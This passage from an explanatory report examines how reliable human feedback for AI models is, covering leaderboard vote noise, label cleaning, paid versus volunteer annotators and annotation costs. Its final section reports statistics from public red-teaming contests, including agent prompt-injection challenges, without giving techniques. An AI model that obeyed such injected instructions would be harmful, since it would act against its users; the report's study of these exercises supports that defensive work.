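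The live site has more data. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 3 million votes, 400 public models and 300 tests of unreleased ones. That is about 9,000 to 15,000 votes per model, so the same share of random votes would cause chance swings about a third to a half as large. But a longer list may also have smaller gaps between neighbouring models.

Nobody knows what share of Arena's votes are careless. Zhao, Rush and Goyal say they have no way to estimate it, so their 10% figure is an assumption. Voters in the RSI Arena study passed nearly all their attention checks, but the checks used off-topic answers, which are easy to spot.

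### When two votes decide first place

A ranking can also depend heavily on a few unusual votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first. The method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and recalculates the scores to confirm that the order changes.

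| Data | Votes or games | Removals that changed first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

In Chatbot Arena, removing two votes changed the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the version that had been second lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Such upsets have a large effect on Bradley–Terry scores. If a model is expected to win 95% of the time, one loss lowers its score about as much as 19 wins raise it.

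Two typical bad votes wouldn't necessarily change the leader. When the researchers removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, or about 575 votes, first place stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. In every other dataset, it stayed the same in all 100. The Chatbot Arena votes left the two versions of GPT-4 nearly tied, but the ranking still placed one above the other.

In the basketball ranking, a small number of games can decide first place even though nobody doubts who won them, so a fragile ranking is weak evidence of careless voting. Replacing people with an AI judge didn't reliably make rankings less fragile, since removing nine of 49,938 AI judgements was enough to change first place in Chatbot Arena.

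MT-bench was much more stable. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that its expert annotators and carefully written questions may be the reason. But it covers only six models, and the gaps between models are likely to be bigger in a short list.

Showing the uncertainty is a better way to present close results. Arena now gives each model a "rank spread", the range from the best to the worst rank that fits the margins of error. But a few influential votes can still change a ranking that accounts for margins of error. In an earlier Arena method, models with overlapping margins could share a rank, and removing 29 votes still changed which models shared first place.

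### Private tests and unequal exposure

Careful votes can still produce a misleading ranking if developers choose which results to publish. Developers could test several versions of a model on Arena and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of 2 million Arena comparisons, found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models in the month before it released Llama 4. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard.

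Publishing the best of several scores overstates a model's quality because the highest score is often partly due to luck. In one test, two identical copies of a Cohere model were submitted and scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. That is right, but a developer who can publish the higher of two scores still benefits from the noise.

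The study gives two different estimates of how much testing several versions raises the best score. One is about 100 points for ten versions, from a simulation, and the other is about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena objected that these gains depend on how much the simulated versions differ, and that the researchers had chosen that amount arbitrarily. It estimated the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

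A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure. With 3,000 votes, a model's score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high on average. If the published model collects another 3,000 votes, the bias roughly halves. A developer can gain more than this by finding a version that voters really do prefer, but that extra gain isn't a statistical error.

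The study also found that Arena showed some developers' models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the maximum for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Models that appear more often get more precise scores, and their developers get more user prompts. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to improve the site for visitors.

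Of 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing, with no announcement. The official list of retired models had only 47. This can distort scores. If a model stops appearing before voters start asking harder questions, its score is based on different questions and opponents than the scores of newer models. The Bradley–Terry scoring model does not account for that change.

LMArena disputed the charge of favouritism, saying any developer could run private tests if the site had capacity. But it promised to mark retired models and to label scores from private tests. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), it added a "preliminary" tag that September. Under Arena's policy of April 2026, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to join the leaderboard, and a score from private testing stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

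Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* also now requires developers to confirm in writing that the model they test is identical to the one they will release. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

Coordinated voting can also shift a ranking.

### Feedback from BlenderBot 3

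Bad feedback can also affect training. Some of the best data on this comes from BlenderBot 3, an early public chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes what users wrote and how they rated the replies.

A conversation counted as adversarial if a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of its messages. About a quarter of conversations met this definition. Paid annotators then rated a sample of messages, with three people judging each one. They rated 74.7% of users' messages as good in standard conversations but only 46.6% in adversarial ones.

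These figures describe what users wrote, so they don't show how carefully people used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Ratings of the chatbot's replies are more informative:

| Users' feedback on the reply | Share that paid annotators rated good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 89.7% |
| None | 82.5% |
| Thumbs down, "nonsensical" | 53.2% |
| Thumbs down, "inappropriate" | 45.8% |
| Thumbs down, "off topic" | 38.4% |

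A thumbs-up gave developers little information, because most replies were good anyway. A thumbs-down was more informative, but annotators still liked around half of the replies that users had called nonsensical or inappropriate. Even in adversarial conversations, replies with a thumbs-up were slightly better than those without feedback (80.9% good compared with 76.6%), so users probably gave much of the feedback sincerely.

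Xu and colleagues trained reward models on different sets of labels and tested whether they could tell good replies from bad ones. A model trained on users' feedback was right 80.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 82.0% after the researchers removed users whose ratings often conflicted with a model's predictions. A model trained on paid annotators' labels reached 88.8% with about a quarter as many labels. Training on both sources raised accuracy to 89.2%. Paid annotators had also labelled the test questions, which may have favoured the reward model trained on their labels.

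Training the chatbot directly on users' ratings helped little. The share of its replies that the researchers' main reward model accepted rose from 83.3% to 85.1%, while the replies' overlap with expert-written ones fell. The share reached 89.5% when the researchers first trained a reward model on the same ratings and used it to label the whole set of replies. Users had rated only about 4% of replies, so the model trained on their ratings supplied many missing labels, and it may also have reduced the effect of some individual mistakes.

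### Random and systematic errors in training

A reward model can smooth out random errors because it learns from many similar comparisons. In tests described in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), researchers replaced some training labels with random ones and measured how often the resulting reward models picked the better of two answers:

| Random labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 25% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 75.7% |
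| 75% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 53.2% |

Accuracy fell by less than five points when the share of random labels rose from a quarter to half. It fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing only when all the labels were random. Accuracy fell less on safety questions than on reasoning and difficult chat questions, where the differences between answers may be harder to learn.

A uniform shift in the rating scale did little harm in the same tests. Raters who add a point to every answer don't change the order of the answers. But a shared preference for longer answers does change which answer wins, so the reward model learns that preference.

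Further training then exaggerates that bias. Suppose voters choose the longer of two otherwise similar answers 60% of the time, as Fradkin and colleagues estimated for a typical difference in length. A Bradley–Terry reward model turns this into a bonus of about 0.41 points for the longer answer. Suppose also that a typical difference in quality is worth one point and that quality is unrelated to length. If training favours the highest-scoring of 16 answers, that answer will be longer than average about three-quarters of the time. The chatbot learns to write similar answers, so the next round starts from longer ones. The favoured answers will usually be better too, which makes the bias easy to miss.

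Random errors can still do harm. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that reward models tend to memorise wrong labels and that later training amplifies the resulting mistakes. Memorisation is most likely when a flexible model has few similar examples to correct each error.

Errors also tend to cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts. Suppose only 10% of labels are wrong overall, but most of the labels on one kind of medical question are wrong. Adding more labels with the same errors will make the reward model more confident in the wrong answers. *CleanRM* (2026) proposes combining a large set of noisy labels with a few clean ones, which could correct such errors if the clean labels cover the questions that people get wrong.

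### Removing doubtful labels

Checking every label by hand would be expensive, so many developers use software to find doubtful ones. Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 such methods in *Clean First, Align Later*, using four preference datasets that included some labels from AI models. Some methods used a language model to judge each pair again, others used reward models, and the rest checked for signs of quality such as a complex prompt.

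The researchers trained the same language model on the original and cleaned versions of each dataset. They then scored its answers with a separate reward model. One of the best methods used a committee of six reward models, which flagged a label if more than half of them preferred the other answer. Deleting flagged comparisons worked better than reversing their labels:

| Dataset | No cleaning | Flagged comparisons deleted | Flagged labels reversed |
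|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged comparisons from HelpSteer2. Many had a poor prompt, such as a greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. Reversing the label doesn't help if neither answer is much good, and some of the flagged labels were already correct.

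In tests of two other methods, removing 20–30% of the data often gave the best results, though the best share to remove varied. Yeh and Li say this matches the known level of noise in datasets such as Anthropic-HH. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* puts the noise in that dataset at 39%. Such estimates can differ because nobody has a list of the wrong labels, and a label that looks wrong may come from someone with unusual tastes.

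This also makes the benefits of cleaning hard to judge. A committee of reward models chose which human judgements to delete, and another reward model scored the results. If all of them score long answers higher, deleting votes for short ones will look like an improvement. In a separate test, GPT-4o rated the cleaned version's answers better or tied in 65–77% of comparisons, but it may share some of the same biases. Yeh and Li acknowledge that they can't measure how many correct labels their methods remove.

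### Giving reliable labels more weight

Developers can instead keep a disputed comparison but give it less influence. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses the Dawid–Skene model to estimate each annotator's reliability and the most probable preference for each pair. The method drops pairs that come out as ties and weights the rest by how strongly the reliable annotators agree. With five equally reliable annotators and the method's scaling constant set to 1, a unanimous result gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 result gets 0.51.

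They tested the new method on two datasets with several judgements per pair. One contained 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, and the other contained 11,824. On each dataset, they trained two language models with three training methods and measured performance in three ways, which gives 36 results. The new method improved 32 of these, 15 significantly, and slightly worsened the other four.

Most gains were modest. For example, with one common training algorithm, a Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on an automatic test rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. The win rate was 35.8% without the reliability estimates and 37.5% without the agreement weights, so estimating reliability accounted for most of the gain. Part of the gain may come from discarding more doubtful pairs, because the method classed 29% of the first dataset as ties, compared with 12% under simple averaging.

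The gains were much larger where ordinary training had gone badly. On the second dataset, one training method cut the Llama model's unadjusted win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%. The new method raised it to 25.6%, still below the original 31.6%.

This approach would be hard to use with people who visit only briefly. Annotators who had labelled only a few pairs got unstable and often very low reliability scores, although they may have been careful. The second dataset didn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated everyone who gave the first judgement of a pair as one person, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. The method still helped, but the reliability scores for that dataset don't describe individual annotators.

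### OpenAssistant's mixed results

Good votes can also be less useful if they concern the wrong kind of answer. Kilcher and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model to imitate OpenAssistant's conversations, then trained it further with a reward model based on volunteers' rankings:

| Test | Imitation only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna Elo, a chatbot ranking | 979 | 1,068 |
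| General language tests | 68.0 | 68.5 |
| OpenAI Evals | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval, programming problems | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The 89-point gain in the chatbot ranking corresponds to winning about 63% of comparisons against the earlier version. The new version solved about eight fewer of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, though this drop could be partly chance. Many users also felt that it followed instructions more closely.

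Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the gains were uneven partly because volunteers had ranked replies written by people, not by a model. People and models make different mistakes, so even accurate rankings of human replies may have contained few examples of the faults that the reward model later needed to detect.

BlenderBot 3 offers some indirect support for this explanation. After one round of training, Xu and colleagues had their reward model label the improved chatbot's replies and used those labels for a second round. The share of replies that the reward model accepted rose from 90.4% to 94.5%. Because the same reward model supplied the labels and measured the result, some of that gain may only reflect the chatbot learning to match the model's judgments, rather than giving better replies.

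## How do volunteers compare with paid annotators?

BlenderBot 3's paid annotators supplied better training labels than its users did, but the two groups did different tasks. Users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down during their own conversations, while annotators read other people's messages afterwards. OpenAssistant and Anthropic are also hard to compare, because OpenAssistant collected rankings of human-written replies and Anthropic collected choices between model-written ones. Two projects outside AI provide better evidence about the effect of payment, because their paid and unpaid workers worked on the same data.

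### Planet Hunters

A planet that passes in front of its star blocks a little of the light, so the star's brightness dips. Planet Hunters volunteers look at a graph of a star's brightness over about 35 days and mark any dips they see. The project's scientists added artificial dips to some of the graphs, so they knew where those dips were.

In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013) gave 1,000 graphs that volunteers had already marked to workers on Amazon's crowd-work marketplace, Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Of these graphs, 250 contained artificial dips. The researchers randomly assigned 356 workers to be paid per graph, per mark or per minute, regardless of accuracy. Workers paid per mark had earned nearly $11 an hour in a pilot, so the researchers adjusted the rates until all three groups earned about $5 an hour.

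Precision is the share of people's marks that fell on a known dip, and recall is the share of known dips that they marked:

| Group | Precision | Recall | Marks per graph | Seconds per graph | Pay per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 0.656 | 0.518 | 1.25 | About 50 | None |
| Paid by time | 0.713 | 0.497 | 1.35 | 35 | 4.6 cents |
| Paid per graph | 0.660 | 0.454 | 1.38 | 21 | 3.3 cents |
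| Paid per mark | 0.635 | 0.485 | 1.90 | 28 | 3.7 cents |

At these rates, volunteers would find 52 of every 100 dips and add 27 false marks. Workers paid by time would find 50 and add 20, and those paid per graph would find 45 and add 23. How people were paid therefore mattered at least as much as whether they were paid. Paying per graph encouraged workers to go faster, while paying per mark encouraged them to mark more dips. Workers paid per mark made 50% more marks than the volunteers but found fewer of the real dips. They may not have been dishonest, since it is easy to see an extra dip in a noisy graph when each one earns money.

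Volunteers' accuracy fell less than paid workers' as the dips became harder to see. On the easiest graphs, volunteers were less precise than workers paid by time or per graph. On the hardest, they were more precise than workers paid per graph or per mark. Some Planet Hunters volunteers are dedicated amateur astronomers, whereas the MTurk workers had only a short tutorial.

The comparison between the paid groups is more reliable than the comparison with volunteers, because nobody was randomly assigned to be a volunteer. The volunteers also used a different drawing tool and tutorial, and their site asked some of them extra questions, which may account for part of the 50 seconds. Mao and colleagues left out some especially confusing graphs partly on the basis of volunteers' answers, which may have made the volunteers look better. A gap of a few points in either direction is therefore weak evidence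 that one group was better.

Many of the paid workers said they stopped because they were unsure whether their work was good enough. On MTurk, rejected work lowers a worker's approval rating, which can shut them out of later jobs. Paid workers therefore have a reason to be careful even when the current job pays the same for bad work, while volunteers have no equivalent incentive.

### Drafty

Volunteers did much better on Drafty, a public spreadsheet of computer science professors in the United States and Canada that anyone can edit. For six weeks in spring 2023, Wallace, Massachi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair and Equitable Incentives to Motivate Paid and Unpaid Crowd Contributions*, compared its ordinary visitors with 115 workers from Prolific, whom they paid $8, $12 or $16 an hour. They checked 341 of the visitors' edits and 340 of the paid workers' by hand:

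| Information | Visitors' accuracy | Paid workers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All edits | 96% | 76% |
| University | 98% | 98% |
| Where the professor got a PhD | 98% | 79% |
| Where the professor got a first degree | 87% | 78% |
| Research area | 96% | 63% |
| Year the professor joined | 94% | 50% |

Visitors were 1.9 times as accurate as paid workers on the joining year, which is hard to find, and 1.5 times as accurate on the research area, which takes some knowledge of the subject. But visitors chose what to edit, while each paid worker had to add a missing professor from a particular university and fill in all six pieces of information.

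That difference alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose visitors and paid workers are equally able, and each can find half of the joining years. They are right about 94% of the years they find and 6% of those they guess. A visitor who enters only the years they can find will be 94% accurate, while a paid worker who has to enter every year will be 50% accurate.

Some of the gap probably comes from knowledge. In a survey, visitors rated their knowledge of computer science at 3.8 out of 5 on average, while the three groups of paid workers averaged between 2.4 and 2.9. Paying more didn't improve accuracy, which was 79% at $8 an hour, 76% at $12 and 73% at $16. These differences could easily be due to chance.

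Letting volunteers choose what to work on also leaves some work undone. Drafty had 2,723 active visitors during the study, but they and the paid workers together made only 1,048 edits, so most visitors changed nothing. Arena's votes have the same strength and weakness, because people vote on questions they care about and nobody has to judge the rest.

### What does payment buy?

The main advantage of paying annotators is control over who judges what. A developer can send them a thousand questions about tax law, or ask ten people to judge the same pair of answers, as Meta's researchers did for Community Alignment. It can also ask one person to judge a pair twice to check for consistency. Volunteers may do any of these things as a favour, but will probably stop if the work is dull.

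Payment also makes training easier, because paid annotators are more willing to sit through it and more likely to stay long enough to use it. Clients can also pay more for harder tasks that few people want to do. OpenAssistant's volunteers, for example, were much keener to write prompts than to do the harder job of answering them.

Clients also commonly pay for annotators to get people of a known age, nationality or education. Marketplaces let clients select annotators by these characteristics, but the records can be wrong. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for data-work platforms, including Outlier and Prolific. If somebody in another country buys a European's account, the client gets labels with the wrong demographics, and reweighting the data by those demographics will make it worse.

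### Anthropic's paid annotators

Paid preference data can be as noisy as volunteers' data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its early data. Workers talked to a model that offered two replies at each turn, and they chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one.

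Payment alone doesn't spread the work evenly. Early in Anthropic's data collection, about 20 MTurk workers supplied roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic read these workers' conversations and kept the ones who wrote well on varied subjects, expecting them to be good judges too. It later had a group of about 30 regular workers, roughly half from the freelance marketplace Upwork, and discussed difficult cases with them every day. Bai and colleagues found it easier to get very good conversations from workers they could pay by the hour, but workers paid per task were faster. Mao and colleagues found the same trade-off.

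When Anthropic's researchers judged about 320 of the comparisons, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time. With no "tie" option, this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26. Bai and colleagues call this poor compared with similar projects, though they suspect the sample was unusually difficult.

Arena's voters agreed with experts more often than that, but this doesn't show that they're better judges than Anthropic's workers. The Arena test used unevenly matched models, whereas Anthropic's workers could be choosing between two replies from the same model.

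Anthropic also had workers review one another's conversations, and found that agreement between author and reviewer was a poor measure of a conversation's quality. The two replies being compared became harder to tell apart as conversations became more sophisticated, so people who often raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores.

Some of the errors were systematic. Anthropic told workers that "lying isn't helpful", but they often preferred replies with broken web links, which they could have discovered with one click. Anthropic had not expected them to do much fact-checking.

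The reward models still learned a good deal from these labels. The largest one chose the better reply in 86% of a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. People in another study averaged 75% on the same set. The model also agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the workers did, as we would expect if much of the workers' error was random and the model had averaged it out. But in the three cases where it was confidently wrong, it scored a polished, misleading reply above an admission of ignorance. The workers' shared habits may have contributed, although Bai and colleagues point out that people had written those replies, while the reward model had learned only from replies by AI models.

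### Annotators who submit a chatbot's answers

Another problem with paying people, since 2022, is that some of them use a chatbot to do the work. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) measured this in July and August 2025 with a five-minute survey about drones and privacy that recorded what people copied and pasted. It counted people as suspected chatbot users if they both copied a passage from the survey and pasted one in from elsewhere, pasted something into every open question, or admitted using AI.

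Xu and Malkin flagged 8% of Prolific participants and 83.7% of MTurk participants. Each group had only about 50 people, so the true figure for Prolific could plausibly be from 3% to 19%, but the gap between the two groups is far too large to be chance. Earlier studies they cite estimated the share at 33–46% of MTurk workers for a summarising task, and at 34% in a survey that asked people directly.

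It is difficult to stop paid annotators from using AI. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use it, the number they flagged fell from four to none, but that could be luck. On MTurk, they blocked copying and pasting, but at least 27.5% of people still seemed to use a chatbot, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an opinion.

Fast completion is a poor sign of chatbot use. The suspected chatbot users in this study took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Yet fast completion is one of the signs researchers rely on most, according to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of 155 researchers. Of these, 100 had paid or recruited crowds to write free text, and 44 of the 100 had noticed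 AI-written answers. Twenty-eight of the 44 had taken fast completion as a sign. More than half of the 44 discarded the suspect answers, but 14% kept them without any special treatment.

Professional contractors also use AI to do their work. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several of the contractors who help improve OpenAI's models had been fired for it.

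These figures concern written answers, and the rate for preference labels could be higher or lower. Pasting two long replies into a chatbot for one click takes some effort, but so does reading them. Most of Xu and Malkin's checks would miss chatbot use here, because a click has no writing style and the annotator doesn't have to paste anything back.

People who copy a chatbot's labels add its preferences to the data, and people who only glance at its suggestions do so to a lesser degree. In an experiment with 410 crowd workers, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that showing workers a model's suggested labels made them more confident but no faster, and shifted their labels towards the model's. Models then appeared much more accurate when the researchers tested them against those labels. F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, rose by as much as 0.56 on some labels.

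Much less is known about volunteers. OpenAssistant banned people it caught pasting in ChatGPT's answers, but we can't tell from the bans how many it missed. Nine of the 155 researchers (5.8%) surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey. The respondents were probably unpaid, and nobody had told them not to use AI, but academics answering a colleague's questions are unusual volunteers. In principle, a volunteer who isn't interested in a task can leave, whereas a paid worker has to finish it to get the money. But points and leaderboards give volunteers a similar reason to cheat.

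### Detecting copied labels

The usual checks on annotators can make copied labels look good. Ten people who copy the same chatbot agree with one another almost perfectly, so a Dawid–Skene model may decide that they are the experts. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a test that needs no gold items. It looks for agreement between people that a chatbot can't explain:

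1. The project gets a language model to judge the same comparisons as the annotators.
2. It sorts the comparisons by the model's verdict, so that all those where the model chose answer A are together.
3. Within each group, it measures how often an annotator agrees with a colleague on the same comparison.
4. It subtracts how often the annotator's verdict on one comparison matches the colleague's verdict on a different one.

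Suppose careful annotators choose A in 70% of the comparisons where the model chose A, and two of them agree 75% of the time when they judge the same comparison. If we match one annotator's verdict with the other's verdict on a different comparison from this group, they agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Their score is the difference between the two rates, 0.75 − 0.58 = 0.17. Someone who copies the model always answers A in this group, so they agree with a careful annotator 70% of the time whether the verdicts are on the same comparison or different ones, and they score 0. Someone who clicks at random also scores 0.

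Zhang and colleagues tested this method on 10,461 comparisons that Prolific workers made between chatbot answers. They replaced some workers with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, clicked at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. The method gave a real worker a higher score than a cheat 85% of the time, compared with at most 70% for the alternatives, including Dawid–Skene.

That is a clear improvement, but it would be too unreliable as the only reason to dismiss somebody. An honest person who agrees with the model nearly every time gets the same score as someone who copies it. The method also works best if the project uses the same model as the cheats, which it would have to guess. It requires several people per comparison and many comparisons per person. The Prolific workers averaged about 180 each, so the method might suit OpenAssistant's most active rankers but not Arena's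 visitors.

### What does a usable label cost?

Volunteers can save a project a lot of money. At $12 an hour, the work that people gave the seven Zooniverse projects described earlier would have cost about $1.6 million. But a project still has to moderate volunteers, check their labels and discard the bad ones. The cost of each label it can use is

(payment + moderation + checks) / share kept + fixed costs / number of labels kept

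where the first three amounts are averages per label collected. Here is an imaginary project that wants comparisons of chatbot answers. Each judgement takes three minutes, paid annotators earn $15 an hour as Xu and Malkin's participants did, and the project discards 8% of their labels, the share of people flagged on Prolific. The other figures are guesses:

| Cost | Paid annotators | Volunteers |
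|---|---|---|
| Payment per label | $0.75 | $0 |
| Marketplace fee per label | $0.25 | $0 |
| Moderation per label | $0 | $0.15 |
| Expert checks at $4 each | $0.20 (5% of labels) | $0.40 (10% of labels) |
| Share of labels kept | 92% | 70% |
| Cost per label kept | $1.30 | $0.79 |
| Fixed costs | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Total for 10,000 labels kept | $15,000 | $27,900 |
| Total for 100,000 labels kept | $132,400 | $98,600 |

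Using volunteers has higher fixed costs because someone has to build a website and look after a community. Under these assumptions, volunteers become cheaper than paid annotators once the project needs about 35,000 labels. A developer who wants only a few thousand comparisons would do better to pay annotators.

The cost comparison depends heavily on the share of labels that the project keeps. If it could use fewer than about 42% of the volunteers' labels, they would never become cheaper than paid labels, however many it collected. Discarding labels also raises the cost of paid annotation. If the project had to discard 83.7% of its paid labels, matching the share of people flagged on MTurk, each usable label would cost $7.36 before fixed costs.

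Discarding labels can also change the results. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A project that filters its data heavily should therefore compare the results with and without the filter, which adds work to the analysis.

The table also treats every usable label as equally informative. If the project needed more than about 1.7 volunteer labels to match the information in one paid label, paying would be cheaper at any size. BlenderBot 3's users supplied about four times as many labels as its paid annotators and still produced a less accurate reward model. On a task like Planet Hunters, where the two groups were about equally accurate, a volunteer label would be about as informative as a paid one.

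Arena's costs differ because its votes are a by-product of a free service. It must run two models for each comparison, and only one conversation in eight or nine leads to a vote. If a conversation cost one cent to run, each vote would cost eight or nine cents before any checks. That is much cheaper than a paid label, but visitors choose the questions.

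## Can volunteers supply red-teaming data?

Arena can't decide what its visitors ask, which is a drawback for a developer who wants answers judged on particular subjects. But visitors' freedom to ask anything is useful in red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model behave badly so that its developer can find and fix the faults. AI Village, a group that runs AI events at the DEF CON hacker convention, describes red-teaming as a discovery problem in *Generative Red Team 3*, because there are too many possible attacks for developers to foresee them all.

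Red-teaming can succeed even if only one volunteer finds a fault, whereas a vote depends on what most people think. Suppose 300 volunteers work independently and each has a 1% chance of finding a dangerous fault. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the same 300 people voted on whether the fault existed, the three or so who had found it would be heavily outvoted.

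Differences in skill also help a group find faults. If 100 volunteers each have a 1% chance of finding a fault, the group has a 63% chance of finding it. If 99 have no chance and one is certain to find it, the average is still 1%, but the group always finds the fault.

It is hard to predict who will be good at red-teaming. The best early performer on Gray Swan's contest site for red-teamers was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

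Citizen science has also benefited from individual volunteers noticing something odd. In 2007 Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher classifying galaxies for Galaxy Zoo, asked about a strange smudge near one of them, which turned out to be a huge cloud of glowing gas. Galaxy Zoo's questions were about the shapes of galaxies, so combining the answers could not have revealed it. Planet Hunters volunteers noticed a star that dims too irregularly for a planet to be the cause. Space Warps was a narrower search, because its volunteers knew what they were looking for and software could combine their votes.

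Red-teaming projects need to let participants describe strategies that the organisers didn't expect. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find faults in image-generating models. For 56% of submissions, participants said they had used no particular strategy or one missing from the organisers' list. The researchers found two new categories by reading these participants' written explanations.

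### What public exercises have collected

Most public exercises are contests with prizes. A few participants win money or equipment, but the rest work for nothing.

The first very large volunteer red-teaming event took place at DEF CON in August 2023. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report that 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with eight language models. Participants chose from 21 challenges, on topics from arithmetic to human rights, and submitted 6,384 conversations they thought had succeeded. Judges accepted 2,702 of these, or 42%, although the slides give the figure as 45.39%.

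*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that each participant had 50 minutes and there were seven judges, which works out to about 900 submissions per judge. The three top scorers each won a graphics card worth $4,500. Judges accepted 81% of those three people's submissions, almost twice the overall rate.

Adversarial Nibbler ran online from July to October 2023. Participants looked for prompts that seemed harmless but produced harmful images. Of the 214 people who tried it, 88 submitted something, and one of them supplied 37% of the 1,518 submissions. Five professional raters checked each submission. Participants earned more points if more raters agreed with them and if their prompts were varied. They competed for leaderboard places and a chance to publish their findings.

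The largest recent exercises test agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as email. Gray Swan ran one in spring 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes, awarded for the number of successes, speed, and being first to break a model.

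A later contest on the same site drew 464 people, about a quarter of the 2025 number (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). The prize money, $40,000, was also about a quarter of the 2025 figure, which may explain the drop. Kahn reports another explanation from Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, who says fewer people are able and willing to do this work now that models are harder to fool and tests take more technical skill to set up. The company opened a $300,000 contest in October 2026, along with training for beginners.

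Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) tested models for cultural bias in late 2024, first with invited experts and then with an online crowd. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) gives results for both:

| Exercise | People | Entries | Judged valid | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | 6,384 submissions | 42% | Seven people |
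| Adversarial Nibbler, 2023 | 88 | 1,518 submissions | 31% | Professional raters |
| Singapore, experts, 2024 | 54 | 2,209 submissions | 60% | Trained annotators |
| Singapore, online, 2024 | 308 | 3,104 submissions | 61% | Trained annotators |
| Gray Swan, 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts | 3.4% | AI, with human appeals |
| Gray Swan, 2026 report | 464 | 67,634 submissions | 13% | Software and AI |

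The 3.4% is low partly because it counts every attempt. In the other rows, people had already discarded attempts they thought had failed. The later Gray Swan contest had a success rate of 3.2% when every attempt was counted.

### Which submissions are valid?

The 31% for Adversarial Nibbler is the share of submissions that combined a safe prompt with a harmful image, as the task required. We count a prompt or image as safe if at least three of the five raters called it safe. By that measure, 71% of the images were harmful, but raters often thought the prompt was unsafe too.

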